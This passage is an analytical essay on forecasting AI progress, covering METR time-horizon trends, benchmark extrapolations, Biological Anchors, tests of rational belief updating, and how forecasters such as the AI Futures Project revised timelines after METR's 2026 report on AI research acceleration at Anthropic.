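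The best models' capability rose by about 0.55 index units a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. On models that Ho and colleagues had set aside for checking, the index explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. SWE-bench Verified scores alone predicted time horizons less accurately than guessing the average for every model, even though the benchmark tests coding.

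Extending the index by three years gave a capability of about 4.4 in October 2028. Under the formula linking capability to time horizons, this corresponds to a horizon of roughly 1,900 hours, close to the working year that a four-month doubling time gives for the same month. This agreement is weaker support than it looks, because the formula was fitted to METR's measurements. The horizon stated in the paper is 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks, apparently counting all 168 hours in a week.

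Ho and colleagues tested the method on past data by extending the trend as it stood in September 2024, just before the first reasoning models. The forecast for the following year was slightly too low, which is encouraging because they had deliberately picked the least favourable date. They also tried to build a detector for changes in the trend, but on simulated data with no change, it falsely reported one 38% of the time on average. The index therefore doesn't reliably show when to switch to a faster trend line.

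A high position on such an index is also weak evidence that a model could replace an employee. Epoch AI, which publishes an index based on this method, tried six models on its own staff's work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch expects of employees.

### A contest between trend lines and people

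*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, February 2025) contains forecasts for three benchmarks that AI Digest's 421 respondents had forecast at almost the same time, which allows an unusually direct comparison.

Pimpale and colleagues first tested six methods on 38 existing models, fitting each method to older models and predicting the scores of newer ones. Predicting a model's score directly from its release date gave a typical error of 12.5 percentage points. Predicting a measure of general ability first and then converting it into a score worked better. They chose Chatbot Arena ratings, which come from people comparing two models' answers, and the typical error fell to 9.5 points. Another measure did slightly better but required more test results for each model.

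| Benchmark | Trend forecast for January 2026 | AI Digest's median for the end of 2025 | Best score at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The trend line was slightly closer than people were on the first two benchmarks, but people were much closer on the third. Three benchmarks are too few to show which method is better. Both methods' forecasts were too high on SWE-bench Verified and too low on Cybench, so replacing people's judgement with a trend line wouldn't have removed either error.

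The RE-Bench forecast was low partly because it relied on METR's scores for eight models, and METR hadn't tried hard to get the best out of them. Better tools nearly doubled Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on SWE-bench Verified, from about 33% with Pimpale's simple tools to 62% with the best public ones. The team therefore made a second forecast of 54% for models using simple tools, but the record scores can't test it.

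Pimpale and colleagues also forecast that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would reach 90% around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. The best score was below 90% at the end of 2025 and had reached 95% by June 2026, so their forecast was off by at most about three months. They expected AI to match human experts on RE-Bench around December 2026, but it did so about a year earlier. Their interval for that forecast, August 2025 to May 2033, included the actual date but was too wide to be much help in planning.

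### Why Biological Anchors pointed to the 2050s

In 2020 Cotra published a much more ambitious extrapolation, the Biological Anchors report, to estimate when developers would have enough computing power to train an AGI. She made five guesses at how much they would need, one based on the capacity of the human brain, and took a weighted average. Then she estimated how fast the supply would grow, using companies' spending, the price of computing and improvements in algorithms that let the same hardware do more. Her median date was in the early 2050s.

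Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* argues that most of Cotra's premises were sound. AI has improved largely because companies built enormous data centres, and she came close on both spending and prices. Her mistake was to assume that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, when later data suggested 200%. At 30% a year, better algorithms would take 53 years to make the same hardware a million times as effective, compared with less than 13 years at 200%.

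Cotra's main source had found that the computing needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012, halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 68% a year. She lowered that rate for her forecast, reasoning that researchers can improve faster on a simple, well-defined benchmark than on a system nobody has built. Her reasoning was sensible, but she should have raised the rate, because researchers had already found most of the big savings on the easy task of matching AlexNet, while there was still plenty of room for improvement at the frontier. She had warned that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model.

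AGI hasn't arrived by most definitions, so nobody can yet calculate the error in Cotra's forecast. Her date looks decades late compared with current forecasts, many of which fall between the late 2020s and the 2040s, and she had moved it to 2040 by 2022. A model rebuilt today would still depend on uncertain inputs. Ho and colleagues put algorithmic progress at about sixfold a year, but their estimates ranged from no improvement to fiftyfold, depending on which models they used.

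### How far can we trust the measurements?

METR's trend has less data behind it for long tasks than a smooth chart suggests. In a February progress report, METR (2026) acknowledged that most tasks in its original calculation took people eight hours or less. To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs both tasks the model completes and tasks it fails. Lee explains that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, which left METR with little evidence for an upper limit on its horizon.

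Converting such problems into months of progress shows how serious they are. The interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, or 3.6 doublings, which is 25 months of progress at the slower pace and 15 at the faster one. Other errors have been much smaller. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting a mistake in its curve-fitting had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, or one to two months of progress. It warned that results were becoming more sensitive to such modeling choices as models saturated the tasks.

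Changing the tasks can change the trend. When METR introduced a revised set in January 2026, it re-estimated 14 models, and the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89 (METR, 2026). *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compared seven models measured on both sets and found that a doubling on the old tasks corresponded to a factor of about 2.3 on the new ones, which is almost exactly enough to explain the shorter doubling time. AI hadn't sped up between the two calculations. The new tasks may well have measured it better, but anyone who joined old figures to new ones would have mistaken the change in tasks for a burst of progress.

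The public also doesn't see all of the most advanced models. Zvi points out that an estimate of how much progress had sped up rose from about 1.7 times to 1.9 times when Anthropic's unreleased models were included. Outsiders can't check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

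Steady progress on METR's tasks does not guarantee the same pace elsewhere. Naam found that between June and October, the length of real tasks OpenAI's agents could do with 80% success grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend would predict. Newsroom America reports that progress on automatically checkable tasks has remained exponential, but that models were still worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

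Costa's audit of evidence up to August 2026 raises a more general objection. He collected records for 62 AI systems and found that only seven had both an estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon. About 73% of the measurements came from METR's time-horizon work, so they share its tasks and methods and can't confirm one another. He argues that forecasters should state which version of a test they use, how they join old results to new ones and how the model was set up. He doesn't call for giving up on dated forecasts, as others have because of similar problems.

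The shortage of compute data is a serious problem for models like Biological Anchors, which rely on estimates of how much ability each increase in computing adds. It matters much less for a line drawn through release dates, as Costa accepts. Trend lines are still most defensible for forecasting a named benchmark about a year ahead, with a range that covers more than one plausible trend. For example, if the best horizon was 40 hours in late November 2026, a doubling time of seven months gives about 145 hours at the end of 2027, and 3.6 months gives about 490, or roughly one to three months of human work. This wide range would still rule out both a sudden halt and the full automation of year-long projects on METR's tasks, unless the trend changed.

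Trend lines are harder to trust the further they are extended. A forecast for 2030 depends on the link between task length and difficulty as well as on the pace of AI progress, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that this link will stay the same for tasks longer than about 30 hours.

### Can AI systems forecast AI?

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters by summer 2026 on questions about subjects such as conflict, economic data and share prices. The superforecasters' answers dated from 2024, so the comparison depended on a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable with time. Matching superforecasters would also be of limited value for questions about AI, since they have often expected too little progress.

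There is less evidence about AI milestones. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well six models forecast advances in eight fields, including AI. On questions about events after their training data ended, all six predicted dates that were too late on average. The median error was 6.5 months for GPT-5.4 and 26 months for the much older GPT-4o. The models dated advances in AI more accurately than those in biology, chemistry, physics or medicine.

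Wu and colleagues found that language models predicted later dates for advances than the actual ones, though one might expect the models to extend a fashionable trend too far and predict dates that are too early. But their method exaggerates the lateness because they asked only about advances that had appeared by March 2026. This leaves out advances that took longer to arrive, so even an unbiased forecaster would seem to predict dates that are too late.

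A question about computer use avoids this problem because nobody knew the answer when the models made their predictions. In April 2026 the best score on OSWorld-Verified was 79.6%, and the researchers asked the models when it would reach 83%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.4% in May, earlier than any of the models had predicted.

In a small comparison, Wu and colleagues found that people did better than one of the models, GPT-4o. Given the same background information on 100 advances in AI, people answered 73% of the yes-or-no questions correctly and GPT-4o answered 52.5%. But the researchers recruited the participants after many of the events had happened, and had to trust them to skip any they recognised. GPT-4o was also weak by 2026 standards, so the result doesn't show that people would beat current models at forecasting AI.

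## How much should a forecaster revise after a surprise?

When AI does something years earlier than expected, a forecaster has to decide how far to move their other dates. Suppose they give a 30% chance that some system will pass the coding test by the end of 2028, but expect next month's news to raise this to 40%. They should raise it to 40% now, because today's forecast should equal the average of the forecasts they might make next month, weighted by how likely each one is. They could stay at 30% if they thought next month's forecast was equally likely to be 40% or 20%. Someone who keeps raising the same forecast has probably reacted too little each time.

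The rule applies to the average revision, so the most likely direction of a revision can still be predictable. The forecast probability of a sudden breakthrough before a deadline should fall slightly each month without one and jump if it comes. Median dates also move later as time passes without the milestone arriving. If a milestone has the same chance of arriving every year and the median date is ten years away, the median will still be ten years away next year unless the milestone has arrived.

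### A test of belief movement

Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, turned this principle into a statistical test. They measure how much a forecaster's probability *p* moves by squaring each change and adding up the squares. They measure uncertainty as

*p*(1 − *p*)

which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a rational forecaster, expected total movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty. The proof takes one step. If the next forecast *p′* averages *p*, then the average of (*p′* − *p*)² is the average of *p′*² minus *p*², and uncertainty falls by the same amount on average.

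Take a forecaster who goes from 10% to 20%, then to 40%, and then to 100% when the event happens. Their movement is 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.36 = 0.41. Their uncertainty fell only from 0.09 to zero, so they seem to have moved more than four times as much as they should. But suppose that at 10% they were equally likely to go to 20% or 0%, at 20% they were equally likely to go to 40% or 0%, and at 40% the event had a 40% chance of happening. Every one of those forecasts was sound, and four paths were possible:

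| Path | Chance of this path | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, 0% | 50% | 0.01 |
| 10%, 20%, 0% | 25% | 0.05 |
| 10%, 20%, 40%, 0% | 15% | 0.21 |
| 10%, 20%, 40%, 100% | 10% | 0.41 |
| Weighted average | | 0.09 |

No single path's movement equals 0.09, but the average does. A reviewer who looks only at events that surprised everyone will see only paths like the last one, so the test needs many questions, including those where nothing happened. If average movement is then too high, the forecaster changes their mind too much for what they learn, and if it is too low, too little.

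The test can also miss an obvious fault. A forecaster who raises a probability from 10% to 100% in nine equal steps has a movement of exactly 0.09, although the direction of the later steps was predictable. The direction of revisions is therefore worth checking as well as their size.

This test is no use for medians, and most published AI forecasts are medians. A median date is the date by which the forecaster gives the event a 50% chance, and its first revision always passes because movement equals the reduction in uncertainty for any move that starts at 50%. For example, a move from 50% to 80% has a movement of 0.09 and reduces uncertainty by the same amount, from 0.25 to 0.16.

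Careless answers can make a forecaster seem to revise too much. In a comment on the AI Futures Project's April 2026 update, one forecaster corrected his description of his own medians after rechecking them, and admitted that his views weren't very stable. If random error shifts each forecast by about five percentage points, every revision adds about 0.005 to the movement. Twenty revisions add 0.1, which is more than the total movement a forecast starting at 10% should have.

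### The AI Futures Project changes its dates

The AI Futures Project publishes its forecast revisions and the reasons for them, but its record is too short for Augenblick and Rabin's test.

| Update | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | about the end of 2028 | about 2030 |
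| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The first revisions were towards later dates. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* reported that Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 before the scenario came out. Lifland's median at that time for a slightly harder coding milestone was 2030, so his December date of early 2032 was a delay of about two years. By then the project had built a new forecasting model. After publishing *AI 2027*, its authors also lowered their estimate of how much AI had been speeding up software research in early 2025. Some journalists treated the December dates as a retreat from a firm prediction. According to Longterm Wiki's *Clarifying How Our AI Timelines Forecasts Have Changed Since AI 2027*, the authors replied that they had never been confident of AGI in 2027.

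About three months later, both men moved their dates earlier by about a year and a half. The AI Futures Project explained that time horizons had grown faster than expected. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Part of the reason was METR's revised set of tasks, which shortened the measured doubling time without any change in AI. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 that he lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. With a doubling every four months, that change alone makes the date about six months earlier. The same model had also helped steepen the trend line, so it affected his forecast in two ways.

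In August the forecasts hardly changed, although the project now relied mainly on how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made them twice as fast and that the gain above 1 doubled every five months. To reach his 20-fold threshold for an Automated Coder, the gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes

log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings

or about 21 months. That gives May 2028.

In April, Anthropic's employees had reported a much larger speedup, averaging four times. Their answers, adjusted for one unusually strong model, implied a doubling time of about 3.5 months. Those figures give a date in early 2027. Kokotajlo had good reason to discount these self-reports, since the developers in METR's first trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. He chose the longer doubling time partly out of respect for colleagues who thought progress was slower.

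He then became slightly more confident because three forecasting methods had given almost the same date. But he had chosen the inputs for all three, and the project's members acknowledged that they might have unconsciously chosen numbers that confirmed what they already believed. Less than three months later, an outcome that had less than a 4% chance in his version of the model seemed to have happened.

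### METR's report on Anthropic

That surprise came from METR's report of 5 November on AI research at Anthropic. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks on the investigation. They studied internal test scores, computing budgets and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees.

According to the results Zvi quotes, Anthropic's models had improved on a combined index of benchmarks 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain this. It found no bottleneck likely to stop further progress within a year, although its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. If AI accounts for 80% of the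 extra 0.9, it multiplies the pace of progress by about 1.7. Kokotajlo's model had given that figure a less than 4% chance.

Five days after the report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. They define this as an AI so good that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than do without it. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. They named METR's report as the biggest reason for their update. They warned that they had written quickly and might have made modelling errors.

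Lifland and colleagues tried several ways of turning METR's figure into a date. Most simple extrapolations gave the second half of 2027, and one gave mid-2028. They also ran their own model and kept only the simulations in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7 times by November, which gave a median of February 2027. This last result deserves the least trust, because it relies on outcomes they had considered very unlikely. If one of those outcomes occurred, the model itself may be wrong. They looked for the mistake but reached no firm conclusion.

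Other people have found smaller speed-ups in the same evidence. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. According to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the philosopher Toby Ord also arrived at about 1.4. Ord reasoned that Claude Mythos came from a much bigger training run, which usually brings a jump that won't repeat. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the benchmark scores were the main evidence Anthropic had left unredacted, but not METR's main evidence overall. METR said that the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. The economist Karthik Tadepalli examined public data expecting to cast doubt on the result, but ended up convinced by it.

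If progress is 1.4 times as fast, rather than 1.9, and AI causes 80% of the increase, then AI is speeding up progress about 1.3 times, which would have surprised the AI Futures Project much less.

### Small shifts and public reversals

Most members of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel have moved much less. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, the institute asked them how important AI would be to society by 2040, on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. The Forecasting Research Institute reports these averages:

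| Group | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

About three-quarters of the participants stayed within one point of their first answer, while 15% moved up by more than a point and 11% moved down by more than a point.

The panel's small shifts don't show that it reacted too little, because the question is about society in 2040. Someone who already expected AI to matter as much as electricity could watch coding agents improve very fast without learning much about AI's effect on society by then. The superforecasters' shift is more suggestive of underreaction, because by 2026 they had reached almost exactly the level where the experts had been nine months earlier. If they keep following the experts, they could update sooner by giving the experts' answers more weight now.

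A few well-known people changed their minds much faster. Twyman reports in *Daily AI Report from D.C.* that Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher and programmer, dismissed AI's output as slop in October 2025 and thought AGI was another decade away. By December he had tried newer coding agents and felt that they were transforming his profession, though Twyman doesn't report that he also changed his date for AGI. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, decided early in 2026 that AI was in a slump. About two months later he said he had been wrong and attributed the change to Claude Opus 4.5.

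Many of the people who changed their minds read the same sources, so their changes of mind are not fully independent evidence. The sources for 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* include METR's time horizons and the AI Futures Project's April update, which also relied on METR's time horizons. Someone who had already taken account of METR's measurements should therefore revise their forecast very little on learning that Wiblin and Kokotajlo had both changed their minds.

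### Overdue correction or over-reaction?

Zvi suspects that many people in November were making revisions to their forecasts that they should have made months earlier, but he also worries that some now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome instead of a serious possibility. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

There is good evidence that part of the correction was overdue. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR's report, it estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. By July, Thomas Kwa of METR had argued that AI was plausibly making Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive, though some of his colleagues disagreed. Earlier surprises had also been in the same direction. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that two models beat its author's expectations,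 which could have been chance, and that Claude Opus 4.6 then did so too. In November, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood said he had been seriously wrong about how much AI would speed up research in 2026.

Outsiders also had a fair excuse for not knowing. Anthropic's public risk report in August said that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. Rodriguez reports that METR calculated 1.97 from the company's private numbers, which hardly anyone reading the public version would have guessed. METR said that the public report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed its early-warning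 threshold. This was new information in November, so a large revision then doesn't prove that a forecaster had been careless before.

A large revision may be an over-reaction, because almost nobody can check the news. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the redactions avoided giving competitors a road map, but accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. Mother Jones quotes a sceptic who thought the report was "missing too much", and Ajeya Cotra, who found it alarming, agreed that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence. The report also covers well-specified tasks at one company, and Naam's figures for OpenAI suggest that real work has sped up less.

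Augenblick and colleagues found in experiments that people react too little to strong evidence and too much to weak evidence. We can't use that finding to choose between the two readings, because the strength of METR's evidence is in dispute. We also can't learn much from the direction of the AI Futures Project's revisions. The project moved its dates earlier three times in 2026, counting the slight change in August, but if earlier and later were equally likely, three revisions in a row would go the same way a quarter of the time.

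A forecaster can take the uncertainty about the report into account directly. Suppose they would give a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027 a 70% chance if AI is really speeding up progress 1.7 times, and 25% if the true figure is 1.3. If they give the higher figure a 60% chance of being right, their forecast should be

0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 25% = 52%

These numbers are only illustrative, but they show how much the result depends on trust in METR. Someone who gives the higher figure a 30% chance should say about 39%. The AI Futures Project was probably right to move towards earlier dates, since even the lower estimates imply some acceleration. Its confidence that the date is in 2027 depends much more on mostly non-public evidence from one company.

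### What helps people revise better?

One remedy is to consider the opposite result. *Considering the Opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) reports an experiment in which people with strong views on the death penalty read studies that supported or contradicted those views. They judged the studies more fairly when they asked themselves whether they would have rated the same methods as highly if the results had gone the other way. Telling people to be unbiased didn't have this effect. A forecaster who is moving their dates two years earlier because of METR's report could ask whether they would have moved them two years later if METR had found no acceleration and Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence. If not, they should ask why they are treating the actual result differently. Guilbault and colleagues' results give less reason to rely on this kind of exercise to reduce hindsight bias.

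The evidence for training is stronger. *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) describes a four-year forecasting tournament in which some participants were randomly assigned about an hour of training in probability and in avoiding common biases. They were 6% to 11% more accurate than the others. In the same tournament, *Small Steps to Accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) found that the best forecasters made frequent, small revisions, while weaker ones tended to keep their first answer or make rare, large changes. The questions were about geopolitics, though, and superforecasters who excelled at such questions still underestimated AI progress. AI news often involves large developments, and a forecaster who always makes small revisions will adjust to them too slowly.

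Written forecasts make the other remedies possible. Because the project had saved his assumptions in August, Kokotajlo could work out that he had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up of 1.7. Without that record, he might have remembered finding it fairly likely, as Fischhoff and Beyth's students probably would have. To apply Augenblick and Rabin's test, forecasters also need to save a probability for the same fixed date each time, along with the reason for every change. Written forecasts let people learn which kinds of news they tend to misjudge, though writing a forecast down doesn't make it more accurate.

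Once forecasters have a record, they can correct for the errors in it. Todd offers a simple correction for the leaders of AI companies, which is to read "six months" as six to eighteen. For a forecaster who expects too little, the correction goes the other way. Suppose someone's forecasts of the best time horizon have been half the true figure, or one doubling too low, in two yearly rounds. Doubling the next forecast would assume that two years are enough to prove a lasting bias. A more cautious method is to multiply the average error by

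*n* / (*n* + *k*)

where *n* is the number of independent rounds and *k* is larger the more the forecaster doubts that the bias will last. With *n* = 2 and *k* = 3, they would add 0.4 of a doubling and raise a forecast of 100 hours to about 132 instead of 200. They should keep scoring the uncorrected forecast too, because it will show when the bias has gone.

A forecaster can keep correcting for a bias after it has gone. In 2025 Lifland set his own date for automated coding more than a year later than his model's, to allow for mistakes that nobody had thought of, and he was later glad he had. In August 2026 he did the same for the same reason, but with a smaller adjustment. That month Kokotajlo partly based his forecast on the *AI 2027* schedule, slowed to 75% of its original pace because events had been moving at that rate. By November, METR's estimate implied that AI's speedup of research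 was five months ahead of that schedule.
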